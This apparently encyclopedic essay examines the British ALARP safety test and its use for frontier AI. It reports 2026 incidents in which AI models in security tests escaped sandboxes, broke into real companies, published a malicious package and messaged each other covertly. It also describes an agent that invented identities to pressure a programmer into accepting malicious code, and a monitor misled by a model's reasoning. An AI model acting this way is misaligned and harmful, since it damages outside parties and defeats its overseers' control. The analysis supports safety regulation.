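# Critiques and defenses of the ALARP safety test for fast-changing AI

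## How the ALARP test works

As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is a test in British health and safety law. A risk is ALARP when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until it reaches that level. The test applies to factories, chemical plants, pipelines and nuclear power stations, and it has recently entered the debate over how to regulate advanced artificial intelligence.

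Statutes mostly use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) instead of ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two as the same test, though some engineers dispute this. The duty holder is the person or company that creates the risk and has the legal duty to reduce it. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for its staff, water on a staircase is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk depends on how likely a fall is and how bad the injury would be.

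### The colliery case and the 1974 Act

The test owes its present form to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The rock had a hidden flaw, and nobody had propped it. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. The only defence was that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the wall had seemed sound, and that if this road needed support then so did every road in every mine, which would be impossibly expensive. The court rejected this all-or-nothing choice because only some roads needed support, and the Board had never worked out which ones.

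Lord Justice Asquith compared the calculation to a pair of scales. The owner puts the risk on one side and the "sacrifice" (money, time or trouble) on the other, and escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The test therefore favours safety, and the owner carries the burden of proof. Asquith added that the owner must do this calculation before the accident, so a court considers what the owner could have weighed at the time rather than relying on hindsight.

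The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which followed the Robens report of 1972, extended the idea to almost every kind of work. Section 2 covers an employer's duty to its employees, and section 3 covers its duty to everyone else whom the work may endanger. This is goal-setting regulation, in which the law sets the safety outcome and the duty holder chooses the means and justifies the choice. HSE regards this flexibility as a great advantage but admits that it requires duty holders and regulators to make hard judgments.

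In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, last revised in October 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to ignore whether a duty holder can afford a safety measure. Inspectors hold every duty holder to the same standard, whatever its size or resources.

### From hazards to a list of measures

The duty holder begins by identifying hazards. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's main account of how it decides what is safe enough, asks only for hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. "Reasonably foreseeable" means what a competent duty holder ought to have anticipated with the knowledge available at the time. A rare but foreseeable event, such as an earthquake, should be included if its consequences would be bad enough. ONR reads the law as covering any foreseeable possibility of harm, even if no one has been harmed.

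The next step is to apply relevant good practice, the established measures that a regulator accepts as meeting the duty for a familiar hazard. Most cases end at this step. If good practice requires a guard on a type of machine, the employer fits it and keeps it in place however briefly the machine runs. The employer does not need to weigh risk against cost, because HSE in effect already did so with employers, unions and others when it recognised the practice. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' published guidance, then technical standards and industry guidance, and finally the unwritten habits of a trade. HSE warns its staff against enforcing a higher standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. A duty holder may depart from good practice if it can show that its own measures control the risk at least as well.

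This shortcut may not work for new technology because, as HSE notes, relevant good practice may not exist. HSE expects the duty holder to follow the closest available practice, then go back to first principles and consider what else it could do. ONR likewise treats good practice as only a starting point in novel circumstances.

The duty holder then lists further measures. ONR summarises this stage in two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why should it not do it? The duty holder should start with the safest option and work down, including partial measures and combinations. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of high-hazard sites, it must adopt every option or combination of options that is reasonably practicable, and inspectors may not accept a less protective one on the grounds that it is much cheaper.

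Under the same guidance, risks are ALARP if neither the operator nor the inspectors can think of a further measure that looks reasonable on its face. The result therefore depends partly on how much they know. At a chemical works, they can draw on decades of accidents and remedies. A young industry may pass the test because nobody has yet invented the safeguard it needs. The duty continues, however, and the question reopens if a safeguard appears later.

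### Estimating what a measure saves and costs

Most of these comparisons need no arithmetic. In HSE's deliberately easy examples, spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, but clearly proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. Formal cost-benefit analysis, which converts both risk and sacrifice into money, is for less obvious cases, usually in high-hazard industries or where a new technology could do serious harm.

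*Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), sets out one of the clearer procedures. The analyst lists the ways a length of pipeline could fail, multiplies how often each is expected to happen per year by the number of casualties it would cause, and adds up the results to get the expected number of casualties a year. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the proposed measure in place. The difference between the two totals is the number of casualties the measure would prevent each year. Dividing the measure's annual cost by that number gives the cost of preventing one death.

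The analyst then compares this with a standard value for preventing a death. HSE's benchmark was about £1 million in 2001, taken from the appraisal of road schemes. UKOPA adjusts it for inflation to about £2.5 million in 2025 and treats that as a minimum. The figure is the value of reducing the risk of death, usually by a small amount for each of many people, not the price of a particular person's life.

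Rules limit which costs the duty holder may count. It can include lost profit as well as equipment and training, but if a plant was going to shut for maintenance anyway, only the extra days of shutdown count. It must subtract from the costs whatever the measure saves it, such as the cost of replacing damaged plant. If the measure moves risk elsewhere, the duty holder subtracts that added risk from the benefit. HSE gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of one large tank, which makes the neighbours safer but increases the risk to the workers who change the drums.

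### The tolerability bands

How far costs may exceed benefits depends on the size of the initial risk. HSE sorts risks into three bands, and its numerical limits for them are guidelines that cover only the risk of death.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops unless the risk comes down, barring exceptional reasons |
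| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator seldom presses for more |

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from what ministers and Parliament were prepared to tolerate from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE cautions that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

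The upper limits for individuals rarely decide anything. Even in construction, which is dangerous work, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. The bands also do not replace the legal duty, which ONR explicitly says applies to risks of every size. A duty holder whose risk is comfortably tolerable still breaks the law if it leaves out a reasonably practicable measure. If a duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable and the risk is still unacceptable, the regulator can move to stop the activity. The bands mostly help a regulator decide where to look and how hard to press duty holders.

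### The formula and a worked example

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, gives the rule as a ratio of costs to benefits. Where the benefit consists of deaths averted, it comes to this. The duty holder must adopt a measure unless

cost > disproportion factor × (deaths averted × value per death averted)

The analyst multiplies a measure's benefit by a number called the disproportion factor, then compares the result with the cost. A factor of 1 gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a higher factor favours safety.

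Suppose a plant could fit a valve for £60,000. The valve would avert 0.0009 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.018 deaths in all. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £36,000. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the plant would not fit the valve, because it costs £24,000 more than the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the plant can be required to spend up to £108,000, so it must fit the valve.

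The example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits further in the future. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE arrives at an effective rate of 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits. That rate would reduce the valve's benefit to about £31,000 and the ceiling to about £93,000, and the plant would still have to buy the valve. The estimate of deaths averted matters more. With the factor at 3 and no discounting, the plant would no longer have to buy the valve if the estimate fell below 0.0005 deaths a year, and an analyst would need good data to tell 0.0005 from 0.0009.

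The factor has no fixed value, because the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross and HSE has no algorithm for it. The regulators' rules of thumb go back to HSE's submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which gave a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Inspectors of high-hazard sites use a factor of at least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable band. UKOPA recommends a flat factor of 10 for pipeline operators that have not chosen their own. At that factor, the invented plant would have to spend up to £360,000 on its valve.

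HSE does not allow cost-benefit analysis to form the whole argument, or to justify doing less than existing good practice. Where the science is too uncertain for the analysis to rule a measure out, HSE's policy is to err on the side of precaution.

It is also unclear whether the disproportion must be "gross". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that Lord Mance, in the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), an independent review for the prime minister, found the case law inconsistent and recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate. The UK government replied in March 2026 that it would define proportionality in secondary legislation, after a consultation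 that summer on options that would not reduce protection. Fingleton's version sets no multiplier and instead lists considerations, including whether a measure would prevent a desirable activity. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of 1, the plant in the example could leave out the valve.

### What the steps presume

In the most hazardous industries, the duty holder records all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A nuclear site's licence requires an adequate safety case, and ONR expects it to show that the risks are ALARP. Major pipeline operators must produce a similar document before they finish the design, with enough detail to show that they have identified every hazard that could cause a major accident.

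Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model on large amounts of data and does not specify its behaviour part by part. People then put the same model to work on many tasks, including some that the developer never had in mind. Anyone who wants to run the ALARP test on a model like this has to supply what a pipeline operator can usually take for granted:

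- Known hazards. A safeguard against a danger that nobody has listed never reaches the scales.
- Usable estimates. Someone has to say how likely the harm is with the safeguard and without it, closely enough for the comparison with cost to mean something.
- A settled design. The argument concerns a particular system in a particular setting. ONR lets the builder of a new reactor reuse the case for an earlier one because the two are copies, and even then it expects the builder to take account of differences between the sites.
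- An assessor willing to find fault. The duty holder draws up the list of options, prices them and writes the case for stopping, so somebody, inside the company or at the regulator, has to want to know what is missing from it.

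## Hazards that have not been identified

A company can follow every step of the ALARP test honestly, adopt every measure on its list and conclude that its risks are ALARP even though its analysis omits its largest risk. The disproportion factor does not help, because it applies only to measures someone has proposed.

Frontier AI developers are especially exposed to this problem because they have few past accidents to learn from and discover some of a model's abilities only after building it. Limiting the duty to reasonably foreseeable risks is fair to them, since they cannot guard against what nobody could have known. It also means an unforeseeable hazard can hurt people without anyone having broken the law.

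### What the courts count as foreseeable

Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act do not mention foreseeability, so the courts had to decide what role it plays. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The museum argued that nobody had shown that the bacteria reached the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It held that a "risk" is a possibility of danger, and that the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone could have inhaled the bacteria.

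In *R v HTM* (2006), the Court of Appeal treated foreseeability as part of the defence. Two men working for a traffic-management company died when their lighting tower touched an overhead power line. The company wanted to present evidence that it had trained them properly and could not have foreseen what they did. The court allowed that evidence, but only to help show that the company had done everything reasonably practicable, which the company had to prove.

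*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned a dumper truck driver whose death had no witnesses and no established cause. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) recounts that the House of Lords held that the prosecution need only prove that the employer had not achieved the result described in sections 2 and 3 of the Act. The employer must then show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The Lords added that the Act is aimed at material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones.

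In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), knitting-factory workers sued under the Factories Act 1961 after losing some of their hearing in noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. A government code of 1972 had set the limit at 90, although specialists knew that lower levels would harm some people. A majority of the Supreme Court held that whether a workplace is "safe" depends partly on what the employer could foresee, and that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the end of the 1980s. The court left in place the trial judge's finding that two large companies, which knew more than most, should have acted five years earlier.

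*Baker* came out while *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011) was awaiting appeal. A worker at Tangerine's sweet factory had died after becoming trapped in a jelly bean machine. Tangerine lost the appeal. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Court of Appeal decided that the reasoning in *Baker* also governed "safety" in section 2 and "risk" in section 3. A jury must therefore consider whether some danger was foreseeable, but the prosecution does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the particular accident.

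These decisions are not entirely consistent on foreseeability. In *HTM* it is part of the defence, so the company has to prove that it could not have foreseen the danger, whereas in *Tangerine* it is part of the definition of a risk, so the prosecution has to address it first. This difference could decide a case about a hazard that nobody had identified.

The courts also describe dangers at different levels of detail. In *Science Museum* and *Tangerine*, they asked broadly whether there was a possibility of injury. In *Baker*, everyone knew that loud noise damages hearing, and the argument was about a band of five decibels. Almost any danger is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. It is foreseeable that a model might do something harmful, but a developer can't choose a safeguard from that description. A developer could choose one if the danger were that a model will invent several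 people and use them to talk a programmer into accepting malicious code, but few developers would have written that down in advance.

ONR also expects duty holders to assess only the foreseeable risks that they can control or influence. When other companies build a model into their own products, it may be hard to say which company should assess which risks.

### Why a model is hard to put through a hazard study

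Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, to find hazards that have never caused an accident. A team divides a plant into small sections and writes down what each one should do. For example, a pipe should carry cooling water to a reactor at 100 litres a minute. The team then applies a fixed set of guidewords to that intention, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". For "no flow", it works out what could stop the water (a failed pump or a closed valve), what would happen next (the reactor overheats), what already guards against this, and whether the plant needs anything more. The team repeats this with the other guidewords, such as "more flow", and then for the other sections of the plant.

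The guidewords make the team consider failures that none of its members has seen. But the team is looking for deviations from a stated intention, so a HAZOP requires someone to have stated how the system is meant to behave.

Hazards are difficult to identify in a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards start from a system's intended use and that most AI standards predate general-purpose models. What such a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and which other systems it interacts with. It is also unclear where the system begins and ends, because one company may train the model, another adapt it and a third sell the result. There is no standard method for listing the dependencies between them, so hazards can be missed where the parts of the system connect. Many lists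 of possible AI harms now exist, but most organisations still do not systematically work out how people might misuse their own systems.

Even where a developer has an intention, it may not be able to say what counts as a departure from it, whereas an engineer can do so for the flow in a pipe. In a technical report on its 2026 security incident, OpenAI observed that developers often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts. This makes it hard to tell when, during training, ingenuity becomes cheating.

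Some researchers have therefore tried starting points other than intended function. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, borrows a method that engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft. The analyst begins with the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each process, including the people and software that supervise the model. For each control action, the analyst considers what would happen if it came too late, at the wrong moment or not at all. Mylius applied this method to a published safety argument for monitoring an AI agent and found causes of failure that a less structured review might miss.

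Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt probabilistic methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. In their approach, an analyst goes through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and traces how each could lead to harm.

Both methods should produce a longer list of hazards than brainstorming. Neither can show that the list is complete, and an analyst who works from capabilities still has to know what those capabilities are. Ziosi and colleagues still consider the treatment of unintended uses and foreseeable misuse an open problem.

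### How well developers can predict new abilities

Developers could list a model's hazards before training it if they could forecast its abilities, but they can forecast only some results well. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text, using trial models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast the success rate on a set of programming problems, but warned that other abilities remained hard to predict.

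Researchers disagree about how sudden new abilities are. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial credit revealed steady progress. The jumps still matter to someone listing hazards, because steady progress on each step of a task can suddenly make a model able to complete the whole task. If an attack takes 20 steps and the model must get all of them right, it succeeds about 1% of the time at 80% reliability per step and about 36% of the time at 95%. A developer that tested only the whole attack would have had little warning of this change.

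Measuring a dangerous ability directly gives a better forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well models could escape from a sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which developers run tests. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes 18 escape scenarios of graded difficulty. The success rate rose fairly smoothly as models used more computation, and larger models did better. No model solved the hardest scenarios, and every successful escape used a publicly known flaw. But while AISI was building the test, one model escaped by a route the designers had not intended.

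This kind of forecast covers what a model can do when asked to escape, but not whether it will try to escape without being asked.

### The break-ins of 2026

That question came up in 2026, when five organisations disclosed that AI models had acted against outside people or computer systems during security exercises. Most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester invents a target and tells the model to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

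| Tester | When it happened | How the model reached the internet | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | Models exploited unknown flaws in a software server | 21 July |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | The test environment was open by mistake | 30 July; September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI allowed access on purpose | 4 August |
| Meta | By early August | The test environment was open by mistake | 5 August |
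| Google | May | The test environment was open by mistake | 18 September |

These incidents damaged computer systems but caused no reported injuries, so they fall largely outside the 1974 Act, which protects health and safety. They are still a good test of the idea of foreseeability, because the testers have published unusually full accounts of what they knew and when.

The mistaken connections are the simplest cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its model, Claude, it had no internet access, but that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises, had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude broke into the real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software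 package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

Google's models were also working in an exercise run by Irregular, and the fictional company again had a real namesake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others. It stopped when it detected that the companies were real. Reuters also traced the break-in at Meta to a configuration error.

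A HAZOP team could have found this hazard because a test environment, unlike a general-purpose model, has a stated design intent. The model is meant to attack the invented target and be unable to reach anything else. Applying the guidewords to that intent reveals several of the failures that occurred.

| Guideword | Cooling pipe | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | No barrier separates the model from the internet |
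| More | The water flows too fast | The model keeps trying for hours at a task it cannot solve |
| As well as | The water carries a contaminant | A server for software packages also carries messages between agents |
| Other than | The pipe carries the wrong fluid | The model attacks a real company with the same name |

This table is easy to fill in afterwards, and hindsight is not allowed under *Edwards*. But "no barrier" is the first deviation a team would try, and a model told to attack will probably attack whatever it can reach. The models did not need a surprising new ability either. Anthropic reported that Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

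OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) had already described a capture-the-flag exercise in which the target machine failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine and used it to obtain the flag. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but any developer who read the card could learn that a model given a task that can't be done as intended may look for a way around the problem.

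Security companies say they had already seen worse incidents. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), the head of Horizon3.ai recalls a prototype that escaped a home network in 2019 through a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that another firm, Xbow, forgot to switch on its agent's guardrails about seven months before OpenAI's disclosure, and the agent stole credentials and explored the target's accounts. Both accounts were published after the disclosure, so they are weak evidence of what other companies could have known at the time.

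Under the approach in *Tangerine*, the danger in these misconfigured tests was foreseeable before July 2026, but its severity was harder to foresee. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not anticipated the incidents in its pre-release testing, although it had already reported milder forms of the same recklessness. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

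Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the booby-trapped package, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In a separate simulation of sandbox escapes, Sonnet 4.6 had the worst rate, at 70%. Anthropic cautions that its simulations push models towards bad behaviour, so the rates are probably too high. Even so, a developer extrapolating from earlier models would not have predicted the figure for Mythos 5.

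OpenAI had a series of warnings, although its case looks harder to foresee because its models got out through flaws that nobody had discovered. Its technical report dates the first attempt to 8 May, when an agent in training could not open the files its task required and tried to reach the internet through the package server. Within days, other agents were using that server to leave each other messages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and instances of forbidden access.

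On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. It shut the server down, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found a new way out the next day, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. By then the hazard was more than foreseeable, because people in the company had already seen it, but those who needed to act on it had not added it to their list of hazards.

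OpenAI's disclosure immediately prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. At least two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files, in some cases since April, but the company had had no reason to look for it.

The disclosure that agents had broken into computers did not lead AISI to expect agents that deceived people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers runs that began four days after that disclosure, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits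 that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also says that it had not anticipated such severe behaviour.

### A duty to look

Defenders of ALARP can reply that the test does not excuse ignorance, because it judges a company by what a competent duty holder ought to have known. A company that should have looked for a hazard and did not is in the same position as one that found it and ignored it. In *Stokes v GKN* (1968), a civil case, the judge said that employers must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) summed up *Tangerine* as requiring employers to look beyond the obvious risks. ONR expects duty holders to allow for uncertainty in their risk assessments and to review those assessments periodically.

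This reply works well for much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI had its own alerts, and Anthropic had its own transcripts. Checking whether a test environment could reach the internet would have cost very little, so a developer could not justify skipping the check under any plausible disproportion factor.

Some safeguards work against hazards that nobody has listed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. AISI discovered its own incident because a general security alarm, which was not designed to watch the test, picked up unusual traffic. A developer can justify monitoring and a quick means of stopping a test without predicting everything a model might do.

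Such safeguards still depend on some idea of what to watch for. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole exercise as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of them.

The duty to look for hazards is weaker where a whole industry has overlooked the same one. In *Baker*, ordinary employers could rely on an official code even though specialists knew that the permitted noise would damage some people's hearing. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in tests of frontier models. An AI developer could argue that it had met the standard of its peers, but in a field with a handful of leading companies, they may all have made the same mistake. However, the court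 in *Baker* held better-informed companies liable from an earlier date. Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else, and a court could hold them to what they know. That might tempt a company to learn less, unless the court also held it responsible for what it would have found by looking.

The duty also does not specify how much searching is enough. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the company overlooked a set of transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It could run this search because it knew by then what to look for. A company can estimate the cost of searching for unknown kinds of hazard but not the benefit, so the ALARP comparison gives little guidance on how far to search.

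Testing frontier models for hazards can itself cause harm. All of these organisations were testing what their models could do, as a duty to look for hazards would require, and the tests caused the break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers to treat the search as a hazardous activity. It says that before an evaluation they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also says they should confirm that the task has a solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its own test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed in messages to each other.

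## Known hazards with unknown probabilities

People already know of several dangers of frontier AI, such as a model helping terrorists obtain a biological weapon or criminals attack a power grid. But nobody can say with much confidence whether the yearly chance of such a disaster is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and the ALARP comparison of costs and benefits may depend on the answer.

British regulators faced this problem well before frontier AI, with genetically modified organisms and bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). When they cannot estimate a probability, their policy is to assume a plausible scenario and decide how to respond to it. This lets them act without waiting for data, but the choice of scenario can determine the result.

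### How HSE handles uncertainty

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Assessors are ignorant if they are unaware of something that affects the risk, such as an unlisted hazard. They are uncertain if they know what matters but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. HSE describes three kinds of uncertainty:

- Knowledge uncertainty comes from sparse or error-prone data. Analysts can express it with confidence limits, and they can vary each input to see which ones change the result and therefore deserve more research.
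- Modelling uncertainty is doubt about whether the analyst has described the process correctly. To predict when a crack will burst a pressure vessel, an engineer has to assume how the metal and its history of stress affect the crack's growth. If nobody can test the rival assumptions, HSE relies on expert judgement, and its confidence depends on how it selects the experts and manages their biases.
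- Limited predictability arises when outcomes are very sensitive to starting conditions, so that two systems that look identical at first end up in different states.

Frontier AI probably involves all three. Modelling uncertainty may be the hardest to reduce, because researchers cannot deliberately cause a catastrophe to test which account of it is right.

HSE also points out that more information does not necessarily make anything safer. Frequent inspections help an engineer predict whether a component will fail, but they don't make failure less likely unless someone repairs the component. Likewise, testing an AI model doesn't make it safer unless someone acts on the results.

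HSE summarises its procedures in a diagram with likelihood on one axis and consequences on the other. In simplified form:

| | Consequences fairly certain | Consequences uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood fairly certain** | Conventional risk assessment | Assign plausible consequences and work through scenarios |
| **Likelihood uncertain** | Concentrate on the consequences | Rely on past experience of the general type of hazard |

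Analysts can test their assumptions in the top left corner. The further they move from it, the more they depend on cautious assumptions that nobody can test. The area beyond the bottom right corner represents ignorance. Where the likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only how bad it would be. Where the consequences are highly uncertain, it deliberately assigns consequences to the hazard.

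HSE replaces conventional assessment with the precautionary principle only when two conditions hold. There must be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence must be too uncertain for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes with the confidence that conventional assessment requires. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive measures.

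An activity's resemblance to another known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how it would cause harm, is enough to show "good reason" before any accident happens. This matters for AI because the worst predicted harms have not happened. A developer could not dismiss a well-argued account of how a model's abilities could lead to a biological attack merely because no such attack had taken place. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it gives some weight to a thorough and persistent search that finds nothing.

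The next step is to construct what HSE calls credible scenarios, which range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. For instance, if a chemical is suspected of causing cancer, HSE can assume that exposure will cause cancer, which leads to very strict controls. An ordinary risk assessment can then proceed on that assumption.

This framework is 25 years old but still current. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the 2001 framework to web pages, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

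### The 2002 statement and constantly updated software

*The Precautionary Principle* (2002) set out a fuller version of the same approach. It was written by the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), which tried to keep risk policy consistent across the UK government. The aim was to avoid "paralysis by analysis", in which officials use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

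ILGRA treats the precautionary principle as narrower than ordinary caution. A chemical plant that handles well-known toxic substances calls for caution because an accident could kill people nearby, but engineers can estimate that risk by conventional methods. BSE and genetic modification were different because even the best available science could not give conclusive answers.

ILGRA says assessors should normally construct several scenarios, including the most likely case and the worst case where possible. They should give more weight to consequences than to likelihood, especially if the harm is irreversible. They can then compare the costs and benefits of safeguards in the usual way, but the comparison should inform the decision, not determine it. ILGRA also wants precautions to be proportionate and consistent with how the government treats other risks, and regards a ban as a last resort.

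The statement shifts part of the burden of proof to whoever creates the hazard, who should at least provide the information needed for a decision. How much further the burden shifts varies by industry. The operator of a nuclear power station assesses the risk, and the regulator asks why it cannot be reduced further. A pesticide manufacturer supplies the evidence, but the regulator assesses the risk.

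Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation that helped design Britain's online safety law, first applied this reasoning to social media in 2019, and then to AI in its response to a government white paper (Carnegie UK, 2023). Companies update online services almost continuously, so a long randomised trial is hard to run, and a new service can spread widely before anyone has established whether it causes harm. Carnegie UK thought AI now posed the same problem. It argued that if regulators waited for evidence to emerge in each sector, the harmful elements would be entrenched before regulators could act.

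Carnegie UK, which did not want to halt the technology, praised ILGRA's version of precaution because it allows economic activity to proceed "at risk" while the science is incomplete. It also noted that section 6 of the 1974 Act already requires suppliers of articles for use at work to carry out the necessary tests, and that the government confirmed in 2018 that this duty covers AI software.

The argument is strongest where early signs of harm exist but nobody has proved the cause, as with social media. It is harder to apply to a disaster that has never happened, although under ILGRA's conditions a plausible theory can replace early signs. Rapid updates also weaken one of ILGRA's safeguards, which is that regulators should commission research and revisit their decisions as uncertainty falls. Research on one version of a model may reveal little about the version that has replaced it.

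### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer is considering a safeguard that costs £10 million and lasts for one year. The safeguard would halve the probability, p, of an accident that kills 1,000 people, so it would avert 500 × p deaths on average. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £1 billion × p. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to £10 billion × p, so on this comparison it must adopt the safeguard only if p is at least 1 in 1,000.

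| Estimate of p | Expected deaths averted | Most the developer must spend | Must it adopt the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | £10,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | £100,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | £1 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | £10 million | Yes, just |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | £100 million | Yes |

If expert estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, they cannot settle whether ALARP requires this safeguard. A developer that would rather not pay for it and a regulator that wants it can each cite an expert in support. Even if p were 1 in 100, most years would pass without an accident, so experience will not settle the argument soon.

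The same estimates do settle other cases. At every value of p in the table, the test requires safeguards that cost less than £10,000 and does not require those that cost more than £100 million. The estimates don't settle the cases in between, which are probably the ones that developers and regulators would argue about.

An analyst could average the estimates instead of choosing one. Suppose the analyst believes p is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average reaches 1 in 1,000 when the higher figure has a weight of about 9%. The developer could therefore refuse the safeguard if the analyst chose a weight of 5%, but would have to adopt it at 15%. The analyst has no more data for choosing the weight than for estimating p.

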